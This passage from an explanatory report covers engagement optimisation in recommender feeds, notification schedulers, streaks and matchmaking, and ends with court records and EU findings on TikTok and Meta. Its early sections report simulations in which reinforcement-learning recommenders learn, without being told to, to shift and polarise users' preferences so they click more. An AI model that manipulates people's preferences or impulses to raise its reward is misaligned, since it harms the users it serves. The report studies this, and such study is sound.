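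Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would do this. A recommender showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user: a strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles tended to rise, up to a limit of 0.75. This rule was based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

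The recommender was trained with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and corrects its estimates as results come in. The discount factor was 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first. The recommender's state contained only the number of articles shown and clicked from each source.

The recommender learned a policy with three phases for left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed them mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the remaining half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. The policy for right-wing users was the same with left and right swapped. In this model, no article could change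 a centrist's tastes, and the policy gave centrists what they already liked. The phases also appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the recommender's training.

Rough arithmetic shows why the middle phase can increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user clicks on a right-wing article with probability 0.1 and a left-wing one with probability 0.4, so showing her a right-wing article instead loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose seven right-wing articles raise her click rate for left-wing articles to the limit of 0.75. Showing those seven loses 2.1 expected clicks, but each later left-wing article gets 0.35 more, which adds up to 5.25 over 15 articles.

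Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder rule, which picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then showed only articles from the source that had done best. It earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that a safer policy could have earned nearly as much as tampering. Yet the recommender learned to tamper every time they repeated the training. The result also suggests that tampering gained the recommender little in this environment. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the random phase would have shown partisan users about three articles from the opposing side, which would have polarised them a little too.

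### What the users lose

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, described earlier, found that RL drove users' preferences towards one spot. The researchers also estimated the value of this change to users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. An item pointing the same way as a user's preferences gives 1 point of engagement, an item at right angles gives 0, and one pointing the opposite way gives −1. Users began with preferences around 130 degrees. The simulation used a model from economics, in which users tended to adopt preferences that would make the feed they expected more rewarding.

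The researchers made users' choices less random near 80 degrees and, more strongly, near 270 degrees. A feed could therefore get more engagement by moving users to either place, especially 270. The long-horizon policy used a γ of 0.99 and the myopic policy used a γ of 0. The table shows each policy's total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, followed by the value of the same choices under other preferences.

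| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Myopic policy | Long-horizon policy |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have developed with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon policy earned 31 per cent more engagement, but the items it led users to choose had no overall value by the users' original preferences. They had even less value by the preferences users would have developed with a random feed. With that feed, users drifted mostly towards 80 degrees, almost directly opposite where the long-horizon policy took them.

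Which preferences should count is debatable. If the standard were a person's original tastes, someone who came to love opera after a few months of exposure would seem to have been manipulated. Carroll and colleagues call that standard very crude. As a second standard, they use the random feed to approximate how people might change without a recommender. They also built both standards into a training penalty, which a later section describes.

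### Why myopic systems also change people

The myopic policy in that simulation pushed users in the same direction, but not as far. A myopic policy will change people whenever the item that gets the most engagement today also happens to change them.

In the ten-item example, a myopic feed shows outrage from the start to a user who arrives with a 0.6 chance of clicking on it, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5. After two items, her chance is 0.8. Even a user who starts at 0.4 can reach 0.8 by accident if engineers have the feed pick one item in ten at random, a common way to gather fresh data. Half of these picks will be outrage, so on average she will have seen two outrage items after 40 items. Her chance of clicking on outrage is then 0.6, and a myopic feed with an accurate estimate of it switches to outrage for good.

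Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, describe a feedback loop. People engage more with some kinds of content, so the recommender shows them more of it. What they see shifts their beliefs and preferences towards that content, which makes them even more selective. None of this requires the software to plan. Stray and colleagues add that the recommender directly controls only how people's engagement affects what they see. The other links in the loop depend on psychology and the rest of society.

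The details of training can also make a supposedly myopic system behave as if it planned ahead. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a repeated game in which cooperating loses half a point now and adds a whole point in the next round. Defecting always scores higher in the current round, so a truly myopic learner should defect every time, even though constant cooperation would earn more overall. Simple myopic learners did defect, but when the researchers added a layer of training that copies the best performers, the learners often cooperated. Earlier cooperation was raising some learners' scores by the time the layer compared them, so the layer kept those learners. The outer loop of company experiments and launches could have a similar effect.

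Q-learning with a γ of 0 sometimes failed the test even without the extra layer. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the algorithm attributed points to the current choice that the earlier one had earned.

Logs from a feed could mislead in the same way. If most outrage items went to people whom earlier outrage had changed, the average click rate for outrage would look high. A system that relied on this average would show outrage to newcomers too. In the ten-item example, newcomers would prefer outrage items to calm ones after only two items.

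### How much the simulations can establish

All these simulations assume that recommendations can change users in ways that raise reward. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift in their news site happens "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves and describe their environment as highly abstracted. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which an RL system would act on its incentive, and warn that real settings may differ. The simulations are tiny, with only a few types of user and a few possible actions. Their results therefore don't measure the size of any effect on a real platform. They show that if recommendations can change users in ways that raise reward, ordinary training methods can find and use those changes without being instructed to.

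The incentive depends heavily on whether real people change in this way, and by how much, which is an empirical question. Small effects matter only if they last and the system's horizon is long enough. If each outrage item in the ten-item example raised the click rate by 0.01 instead of 0.1, outrage would overtake calm only at the 22nd item, and a policy that looked ten items ahead would keep showing calm items. If the user saw three items a day and her click rate fell back to 0.4 overnight, outrage would never overtake calm.

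In their 2023 review, Stray and colleagues found evidence for each link of the feedback loop in at least some settings, but the effects tended to be small or to depend on context. The only study they knew of that modelled the whole loop was a simulation. They noted that small average effects could hide large effects on a few people, or effects that build up over years. A later section covers experiments on real users.

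Even if changing users would increase long-term engagement, the strategy may be hard to learn. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender on recorded listening sessions. Their paper, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, lists several obstacles to using reinforcement learning in recommendation, including very sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward, and the difficulty of evaluating a policy without trying it on people.

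Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Engineers can estimate how a new policy would perform from an old policy's logs by giving each recorded session a weight. They divide the probability that the new policy would show each item by the probability that the old one did, then multiply these ratios. Suppose the old feed showed outrage one time in ten, at random. Only one ten-item session in ten billion would be all outrage, and that session would have a weight of ten billion when engineers evaluated a policy that always shows outrage. The logs would probably contain no such session. Matveev and colleagues limit the problem by keeping only some of the ratios, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. They also train a model that simulates listeners' responses, which has its own biases.

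These problems make it hard to jump straight to an unfamiliar long-term strategy, but they are less of a barrier to gradual change. If a company regularly retrains its feed on recent data, each version could show slightly more outrage than the one before and supply the data for the next.

### Reinforcement learning in deployed feeds

Companies use RL in live feeds, although much of it optimises only for the next item. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 YouTube system as the cleanest public case of a formal RL result in a working product. The system only nominated videos for a pool, which a separate model used to build the page. YouTube judged the system on how long people spent watching.

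YouTube later gave RL a larger role. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google launched first on YouTube's watch page and then on its home and Shorts pages. The system models ranking as a Markov decision process with a discount factor. For each video, it estimates the chance that the user will click on it, the chance that she will abandon the page when she reaches the video, and the "lift", which is how much more future reward the whole platform can expect if she clicks on the video than if she abandons the page. To score the video, the system divides the click probability by the sum of the click and abandonment probabilities, then multiplies the result by the lift.

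For example, suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of clicking on video A and a 10 per cent chance of abandoning the page there, and A has a lift of 3. A then scores 2.0. If both chances are 10 per cent for video B and its lift is 5, B scores 2.5 and the system ranks it first, although the user is only half as likely to click on it. The system can give up a likely click now for more reward later, which a myopic policy cannot do.

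The main reward is a measure of users' satisfaction with what they watch, which is probably a better target than clicks. In live tests, the first version improved long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent over the previous system, and a better model of clicking and leaving added 0.66 per cent. But the lift still includes any future reward that follows a click, whatever the reason, so a video that made someone easier to satisfy later would score higher for it. The reported gains don't show whether this has happened, because satisfaction can rise when a feed serves people better or when it changes what satisfies them.

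Kuaishou has also used RL to estimate the value of long-term relationships between viewers and creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this method raised revenue by 38.64 per cent in a test on more than 20 million users of a live-streaming feed. On the company's short-video feed, it raised average watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. Kuaishou considers that retention gain highly significant because, at its scale, it represents many people.

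Other systems use RL without a long horizon. Kuaishou's OneRec generates recommendations directly, much as a language model generates text. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that it handles about a quarter of the company's recommendation requests and raised time spent in the main app by 0.54 per cent and in a lighter version by 1.24 per cent. During RL training, OneRec proposes 512 videos for a user, and a separate network scores each one from predicted responses such as likes and long views. The score doesn't depend on how the video affects the user's behaviour next week. Matveev and colleagues likewise say that the training of OneRec and a similar system aligns recommendations with the scoring model and does not optimise long-term reward.

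Recent work on such systems has concentrated on other problems. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a policy trained only on a scoring model may learn to exploit that model's errors, and describes a move towards feedback from real users. Zheng, Li and colleagues try to make training more stable in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (November 2026), a paper partly from Kuaishou. They too train only for the next item, using scores from a fixed model.

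Cost may be one reason long-horizon RL is not more common. *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a way to train recommenders for whole sessions, describes moving from supervised training to RL as costly, risky and resource-intensive. In 2024, Wu and colleagues wrote that most existing systems, including those at Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, still used a hand-designed formula to combine predictions and searched for the formula's best settings.

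A system without RL can still have a long horizon, as Pinterest's use of early signs of a return visit showed. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes another Pinterest project, used people's visits to content they had already saved as a stand-in for retention, and reported 0.1 per cent more active users in a test on 24 million people. Whether a feed has an incentive to change people therefore depends on what the company rewards and how long it measures results before deciding which version to keep, as well as on whether it uses RL.

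## How timing and rewards are tuned to keep people returning

A company that measures return visits can raise them by changing when things happen, as well as what it shows. Pacing is the timing and rhythm of content, rewards and messages, and it affects how often and how long people use a service. Pacing decisions include when to send a notification, where in a session to put the best videos, when to give a reward, and whether to leave a natural stopping point. Designers can make these decisions once for everyone, or software can learn to make them differently for each person.

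Suppose a viewer closes an app after three dull videos in a row, and the feed has only four good ones for her. If the good ones come first, she watches seven videos. If two dull videos come before each good one, she watches 15. She enjoys four videos either way. A policy trained to maximise the number of videos she watches could learn to ration the good ones, even if nobody had thought of rationing.

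### How Duolingo chooses a reminder

Duolingo, a language-learning app, reminds its users to practise every day. It once picked each reminder at random from a pool of pre-written messages. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes the method that replaced this. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from the same options and gradually settles on those that work most often. In Duolingo's case, the options are reminders, and a reminder works if the user completes a lesson.

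Engineers began by analysing about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks. The version of these data that Duolingo released to other researchers records which message each person got and whether they responded within two hours. For each learner, the algorithm then works roughly as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. It rules out messages that don't apply. A reminder about a bet on keeping up a streak makes sense only for someone who has placed one.
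2. It scores each remaining message against others sent to the same type of learner. Suppose 60 per cent of people with long streaks do a lesson after message A and 62 per cent after other messages, while 12 per cent of newcomers do one after message B and 10 per cent after others. A has the higher raw rate only because people with long streaks practise anyway. The fair scores are −2 for A and +2 for B.
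3. It lowers the score of any message the learner has seen recently, because messages lose their force with repetition and regain it after a rest. If the penalty starts at 4 points and halves every five days, B falls behind a message with a score of 0.5 and overtakes it again after about a week.
4. It favours messages with high scores, sometimes tries others, and records whether a lesson follows.

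Duolingo reports that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the method was especially good at bringing back new learners. The best message depended on which language people were learning. "Time for [language]" did very well with people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English.

Duolingo's algorithm selects the wording of practice reminders, while a simpler rule sets their timing. In an interview excerpted on Lenny Distilled, a member of Duolingo's team explains that the reminder goes out 23 and a half hours after the learner's practice the previous day. The timing therefore follows each person's routine, but no software learned the rule from users' responses. Elsewhere, language models now write the messages. *PushGen* (2025) reports that using a language model to rewrite machine-generated notifications raised their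 click rate by 14 per cent.

### A scheduler that learns when to interrupt

Other companies let software decide when to send notifications. Twitter used RL to do this, and a live test showed better user retention (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, *Is now a good time?*). *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheduler used on Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, which has more than a billion users. Evaluating every user every second would take too much computation, so the system also decides when to evaluate each user again.

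A planning model sets how long the system waits before it next considers sending a notification. The model estimates the probability that the wait should exceed each of 100 time limits, multiplies each probability by the gap between that limit and the previous one, and adds the results. With only three limits, of 10, 30 and 60 minutes, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the wait would be 10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.2, or 27 minutes. When the wait ends, or when an event occurs such as a favourite creator starting a live broadcast, a small model checks whether the moment looks promising. It rejects about three-quarters of these moments. For the rest, a larger model compares the value of sending a notification now with the value of holding back. The planning model then sets the next wait.

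The value of a notification depends on how likely the user is to open the app that day and how likely she is to have a bad experience, such as one that leads her to turn notifications off. Engineers set how much the risk of a bad experience counts against the chance of a visit, and can change this weight without retraining. Opening the app again the same day adds no value, which reduces the incentive to pester a user who has already opened it.

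In a 14-day test on randomly assigned users, the system raised the number of days on which people used Douyin by 0.28 per cent compared with the previous method, which planned each day's notifications in advance. It also led 1.9 per cent fewer people to turn notifications off, so software that learns when to interrupt people can also annoy them less. Gaps of under 20 minutes between notifications became 36 per cent less common. One change to the larger model cut the share of users who got more than 30 notifications a day by 9 per cent. It also raised the share who got between one and 20, which the paper calls moderate, by 20 per cent.

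The scheduler also adjusts to people's habits, so when someone hasn't opened Douyin by evening, it becomes more likely to send her a notification if she normally uses the app a lot, and less likely if she seldom does, because the notification would probably be wasted. A heavy user who was trying to take a day off would look the same in the log as one who had been busy. The test counted a bad experience only when someone turned notifications off, so it would have missed a user who regretted spending the evening on the app.

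### Scroll, autoplay, streaks and unpredictable rewards

Infinite scroll loads more content as a user nears the bottom of the page, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Both remove a natural stopping point, much as some companion chatbots do when they try to keep a user talking after a goodbye. Both features work the same way for everyone, and only the choice of what comes next adapts to the person.

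Autoplay also changes the data that the adaptive part learns from. In one layout of Kuaishou's app, users choose a video by its thumbnail, so a click is a sign of interest. In the most common layout, videos start automatically. *KuaiRand* (2022), a paper on a Kuaishou dataset, explains that viewing time then becomes an important signal of satisfaction. But if someone puts down her phone to answer the door, the video keeps playing, and the system may count the rest of it as a sign that she is satisfied.

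A variable reward is one whose timing or size a person can't predict, like the payout of a slot machine. If a game gives every player the same odds of a random prize, the variable reward is a fixed feature. In a feed, variable rewards appear without anyone adding them, because some videos are better than others. They become adaptive when the ranking controls how the good videos are spaced, as in the example of the viewer with four good videos.

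A streak is the number of consecutive days on which someone has used an app. The counting rule is fixed, but the streak's appeal changes as it grows. In a post on how streaks build habits, Duolingo points out that a third day makes a two-day streak 50 per cent longer, while day 201 adds only 0.5 per cent to a streak of 200. The company therefore tries to make each extension feel satisfying. Adding one animation made new learners 1.7 per cent more likely to be using the app a week later.

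Duolingo's team has run more than 600 experiments on streaks in four years, according to an interview on Lenny Distilled. The interviewee recommends giving people more flexibility when a streak is new and less once it is long. This rule treats everyone with the same streak length alike, so the feature adapts mainly when the company chooses which version to keep. Many learners welcome the pressure because they chose to study a language and know they need regular practice. A streak counter is harder to justify in an app that people already wish they used less.

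### Choosing opponents to keep players playing

Online games can pace wins and losses by choosing each player's opponents. Most matchmaking software pairs people of similar skill, on the assumption that players prefer fair contests. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), a paper partly from the games company Electronic Arts, proposed choosing opponents to maximise engagement instead. It found that the proportion of players who stopped playing for a week depended on the results of their last three matches.

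| Last three results | Stopped playing for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose Ann has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his. If Ann beats Ben, her risk of stopping is about 2.7 per cent and his is 4.9, a total of 7.6. If Ben wins, the total is 8.8. Software that minimises the total would therefore look for an opponent for Ann who is weaker than she is and on a winning run. The proposed system estimates each player's chance of winning, calculates the expected total risk for every possible pair in the waiting pool, and picks the set of pairs with the lowest sum. Ann gets an easier match when she is close to giving up, and someone else gets a harder one. Players who assume the game matches them with equals would have little chance of noticing.

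The researchers tested the method only in simulation, using data from 36.9 million real matches. With 500 players waiting, it kept an average of 261.2 of them playing within the next eight hours, against 259.2 for matching by skill and 259.7 for random pairs. With 100 players, it did worse than matching by skill. The paper estimates that the advantage could grow to 15 per cent over 20 rounds, but this assumes that a gain of 0.7 per cent compounds every round. The simulated players also quit according to the same model that the matchmaker used to predict quitting, which real players may not do. The paper doesn't show that Electronic Arts used the method in a game, but it notes that a company could use it to maximise playing time or spending instead.

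### Optimising the return visit

Kuaishou's retention policy, described in the first section, has run on real users. People return for many reasons unrelated to the feed, and heavy users return quickly whatever it shows them. To account for this, Cai and colleagues divided each user's actual time away by their predicted time away, so that the policy was rewarded when someone came back sooner than expected. They also trained separate policies for more and less active users. Because the result of a session arrives hours or days later, they added watch time, likes and other immediate responses as early signals.

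In a simulator built from app logs, users returned after an average of 2.00 days under a basic version of the method that considered only the next return. The average fell to 1.96 days when later returns were also counted, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, and to 1.89 days under the full method. In the live trial, the share of users who came back the next day settled 0.053 per cent higher than under the older method. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of them.

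Later work at Kuaishou continued in this direction. *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024) describes an uplift model, which estimates how much difference an action makes to a particular person compared with not taking it. The system now serves all of the app's users, and it raised next-day retention by 0.034 per cent and watch time by 0.188 per cent. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that a new system for choosing notifications raised daily users by 0.181 per cent and time in the app by 0.148 per cent. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024), which used a simulator, and *SaFRO* (2026), which concerns video search, still use the 2023 method as a standard for comparison.

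### When impulse misleads the optimiser

Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of user satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves helps to show when this is reasonable. In the model, content's "moreishness" is the chance that the impulsive self carries on after an item. The reflective self can choose to leave only when the impulsive self doesn't react, but the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

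The company can see how long a session lasts but not the user's net benefit, which in the earlier notation is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). Suppose the earlier user, who had no impulsive self, watched 10 items and gained 5 units. Two different changes to the feed could each lengthen her session to 14 items, so a test of session length would rate them equally. The first holds her real interest for longer by raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93, and she gains 7 units. The second raises p from 0 to 0.8, and she gains only 1 unit.

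If the company keeps raising p, her sessions reach 15 items when p is about 0.83. At that point her gain is exactly zero, and any further increase in p makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

Autoplay raises p because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to take over, and suggested breaks lower it. After a break, people who still find the videos worthwhile will mostly continue, but those watching on impulse may leave. A company could therefore use breaks to test its content, since many departures would suggest that people were watching on impulse. It could also survey people after sessions of different lengths, or check whether the number of visitors falls as sessions get longer.

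In this model, return visits indicate benefit better than session length does, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. Notifications could weaken that connection. Kleinberg and colleagues note that videos embedded in other services can draw people in before the reflective self can refuse, and a well-timed notification might do the same. Higher retention would then partly measure impulse. The model also leaves out habit, because it assumes that what a user watches today doesn't change how much she wants to watch tomorrow.

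### An experiment on habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both habit and self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and recorded their phone use with an app. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

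The first was a payment of $2.50 for each hour by which people cut their use over three weeks. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, people still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Without habits, their use should have returned to normal. Participants had predicted this lasting effect fairly accurately. Yet those who learned of the payment three weeks ahead hardly cut down before it began, which suggests that people know about their habits but don't take them into account.

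The second treatment let people set daily time limits on their own apps. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit immediately. The limits were optional, but 78 per cent of people set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that at least some expected to have trouble stopping when they intended to.

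Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would use these apps for 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31 per cent, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than double the effect of the limits, because in the model each day's overuse also increases the desire to use the apps later. The 31 per cent depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, while the 22 and 56 minutes are measured effects. None of these figures separates the influence of ranking, autoplay or notifications from the general appeal of the apps.

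The experiment used volunteers and took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimated self-control problem larger. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits, and offering the tool alone would probably have had less effect. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, adds that short videos have since become much more popular, and that the results may reveal little about children because the participants' average age was 34.

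### Addiction, habit or ordinary enjoyment

Whether any of this counts as addiction depends partly on the definition. Economists generally mean habit combined with self-control problems, and the experiment found both. Psychologists often look for symptoms such as withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of life. In the 2020 survey, 41 per cent of participants often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction. Those who favour the word also point to recognised disorders that involve no drug. DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, includes gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization lists gaming disorder. Courts and regulators have examined the same features, as the next section describes.

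Sceptics can reply that DSM-5 contains no diagnosis of social media addiction and that researchers still disagree about how to define it. Some of the survey's milder signs, such as checking a phone on waking, may just be part of an ordinary morning routine. Paying people to cut down improved their overall well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. But the interventions were short, so the results don't rule out larger effects from years of heavy use.

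Habit alone is weaker evidence of harm. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that it may come from learning to get more out of a service, for example by building up a list of people worth following. Many people also enjoy these apps. About 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, and only 19 per cent felt that their phones made their lives worse. The 2026 brief estimates that self-control problems with social media cost about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the value that users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

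These findings are compatible, because people can benefit from something and still use more of it than they planned. Most participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, although they could loosen them for the next day at any time. This is evidence against the view that people exceed their plans only because they underestimate how much fun they will have. The experiment therefore supports "addiction" in the economists' sense for the average participant, but it did not diagnose anyone. Participants also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

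## What company records and official findings show about major platforms

Allcott and colleagues measured how much people overuse social media, but not which features cause it. The companies are better placed to find out because they test changes on some users before releasing them to everyone, but they seldom publish the results. Two official processes have made some of this evidence public. In the United States, states, school districts and families have sued TikTok, Meta, Snap and YouTube over harm to young people, and the courts have released some of the companies' internal documents. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates whether they have done so.

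The American documents need careful reading because the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts chose most of the passages that have become public, and many are undated. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares these documents with the risk assessments that TikTok and Meta publish in Europe, and notes that the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. A quoted message is good evidence that someone at a company wrote it, but weaker evidence of what the company believed or what happened to its users.

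Some of the effects in these records come from people's decisions about whether a feed has an end, whether videos start by themselves and which settings are on by default. Others can arise without anyone choosing them, as the ranking system learns from users' behaviour what to show each of them.

### TikTok

The released documents give the most detail on TikTok's screen-time tools, which tell people when they reach a daily limit, suggest breaks and remind them to sleep. In its 2024 lawsuit, Kentucky quoted TikTok's global head of research and development as willing to accept a 5 per cent drop in viewing time from these tools among minors and "excessive users". Chapman and Steinberg report that staff then tracked the tools to keep the drop within this "guardrail". One employee warned that the company could lose revenue because the people affected also saw advertisements.

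The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app, so a 5 per cent cut would be at least 12 minutes each. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, TikTok's own tests found that the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. TikTok was therefore willing to lose some viewing, but at least at first it capped how much the tools could reduce use. The optional limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16 per cent, which would have exceeded TikTok's cap.

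Few TikTok users used the tools they had to switch on themselves. During 2024, between 77 and 91 per cent of users had the daily-limit reminder, which TikTok had made the default the year before, but only about 1.5 per cent used screen-time breaks and at most 1.8 per cent used sleep reminders. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change the settings. When TikTok showed people a video suggesting a break, 91 per cent watched less than five seconds of it, according to an undated internal study. These results come from defaults and menus that no ranking system chose.

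In a strategy document on digital wellbeing, TikTok staff described compulsive use as "rampant". Elsewhere they wrote of "the variability of rewards (which is what makes the app so addictive)". According to the company's data, 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, and 25 per cent of those aged 16 or 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m., although it is unclear how many nights this covers.

Some of the largest numbers in the lawsuits are doubtful. One expert reports that 13 per cent of American minors on TikTok, or nearly 9 million people, used it for more than 3.5 hours a day. That would give TikTok about 69 million American users under 18, nearly every child in the country. Another expert cites 10 million users who spent more than six hours a day on the app. Chapman and Steinberg presume that these were American minors, but the figure probably covers users of all ages worldwide. TikTok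 labelled this level of use "objective harmful usage" and placed it at the 99th percentile, and if 10 million people are the top 1 per cent, the whole group numbers a billion.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, which it said "rewards" people with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode". A researcher he interviewed inferred that the Commission considered TikTok's existing measures, including its screen-time limits, insufficient. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them.

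The Commission's preliminary findings remain allegations until it makes a final decision. Before then, TikTok can respond in writing and the two sides exchange information. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

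On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time about TikTok's For You feed, the app's central stream of personalised videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole effect" and considers it harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

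Unlike infinite scroll, a rabbit hole doesn't have to be designed, because a ranking system can learn to create one. A feed that recommends more of whatever people respond to will recommend more sad videos to people who respond to them, just as it would with cookery videos, even if nobody at TikTok has thought about sadness. The Commission's case therefore concerns how TikTok assessed and reduced the risk, and doesn't depend on showing that anyone wanted to make users unhappy.

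TikTok answered that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that its users have direct control over what they see. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, quotes this reply but sides with the Commission. She cites research by Amnesty International, the campaign group she writes for. In some of its tests, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour. These tests show what the feed can do to an account that keeps engaging with sad videos, but not how many real children this happens to.

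TikTok disputes Amnesty's conclusions too. In its 2025 risk assessment, the company said it spaces out videos on certain subjects, including extreme dieting and mental health. As Chapman and Steinberg point out, the assessment gives few details of how well its safeguards work. The American documents don't provide these details either, because they contain little about what TikTok's recommender has learned to show people.

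### Meta

Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed is an early example of a deliberate choice with unintended effects. That January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Engineers gave comments and reshares more weight in the ranking. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal described internal memos in which Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new weights. The company replied that a ranking change had not caused society's divisions, many of which were older than Facebook.

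Meta's later internal research examined what the company calls "problematic use", which its researchers defined to include lost sleep, less control over their time, and harm to productivity or relationships. They estimated that it was most common among teenagers and young adults and declined with age. Chapman and Steinberg write that more than 12 per cent of Facebook users worldwide reported problematic use of their own.

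Meta's researchers looked for signs in how American teenagers used Instagram between midnight and 4 a.m., such as repeatedly opening the app or frequently checking notifications. They found at least one sign in 11.7 per cent of the teenagers, about 1.5 million people. A teenager chatting with friends on a Saturday night could easily show one, so these signs are not a diagnosis.

Notifications started 33 per cent of teenagers' sessions during those hours. This could be because software had learned when people respond, or because friends were sending messages at one in the morning. The figure doesn't show how many of these teenagers would otherwise have been asleep. But once a company has such a figure, it is choosing to leave night-time notifications on, whether a person or software set their timing. Some of the research predates protections Meta has since introduced, so the same measurements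 might be lower today.

The evidence about Meta's safeguards resembles the evidence about TikTok's. Meta offered a reminder to take a break, but users had to switch it on. Its staff correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not do so. One of the plaintiffs' experts describes an internal document with ratings of "High" for the company's awareness of problematic use and "Mid-Low" for its investment in products to address it. Staff also noted that people who joined Facebook at about 10 to 12 years old stayed longer than any other age group, although the minimum age is 13. That gives Meta a commercial reason to attract children early, but it doesn't show that Meta designed any particular feature to make them dependent.

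In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram and found that Meta had done too little to reduce the risks to users' mental health. Meta, like TikTok, can contest these preliminary findings before any final decision.

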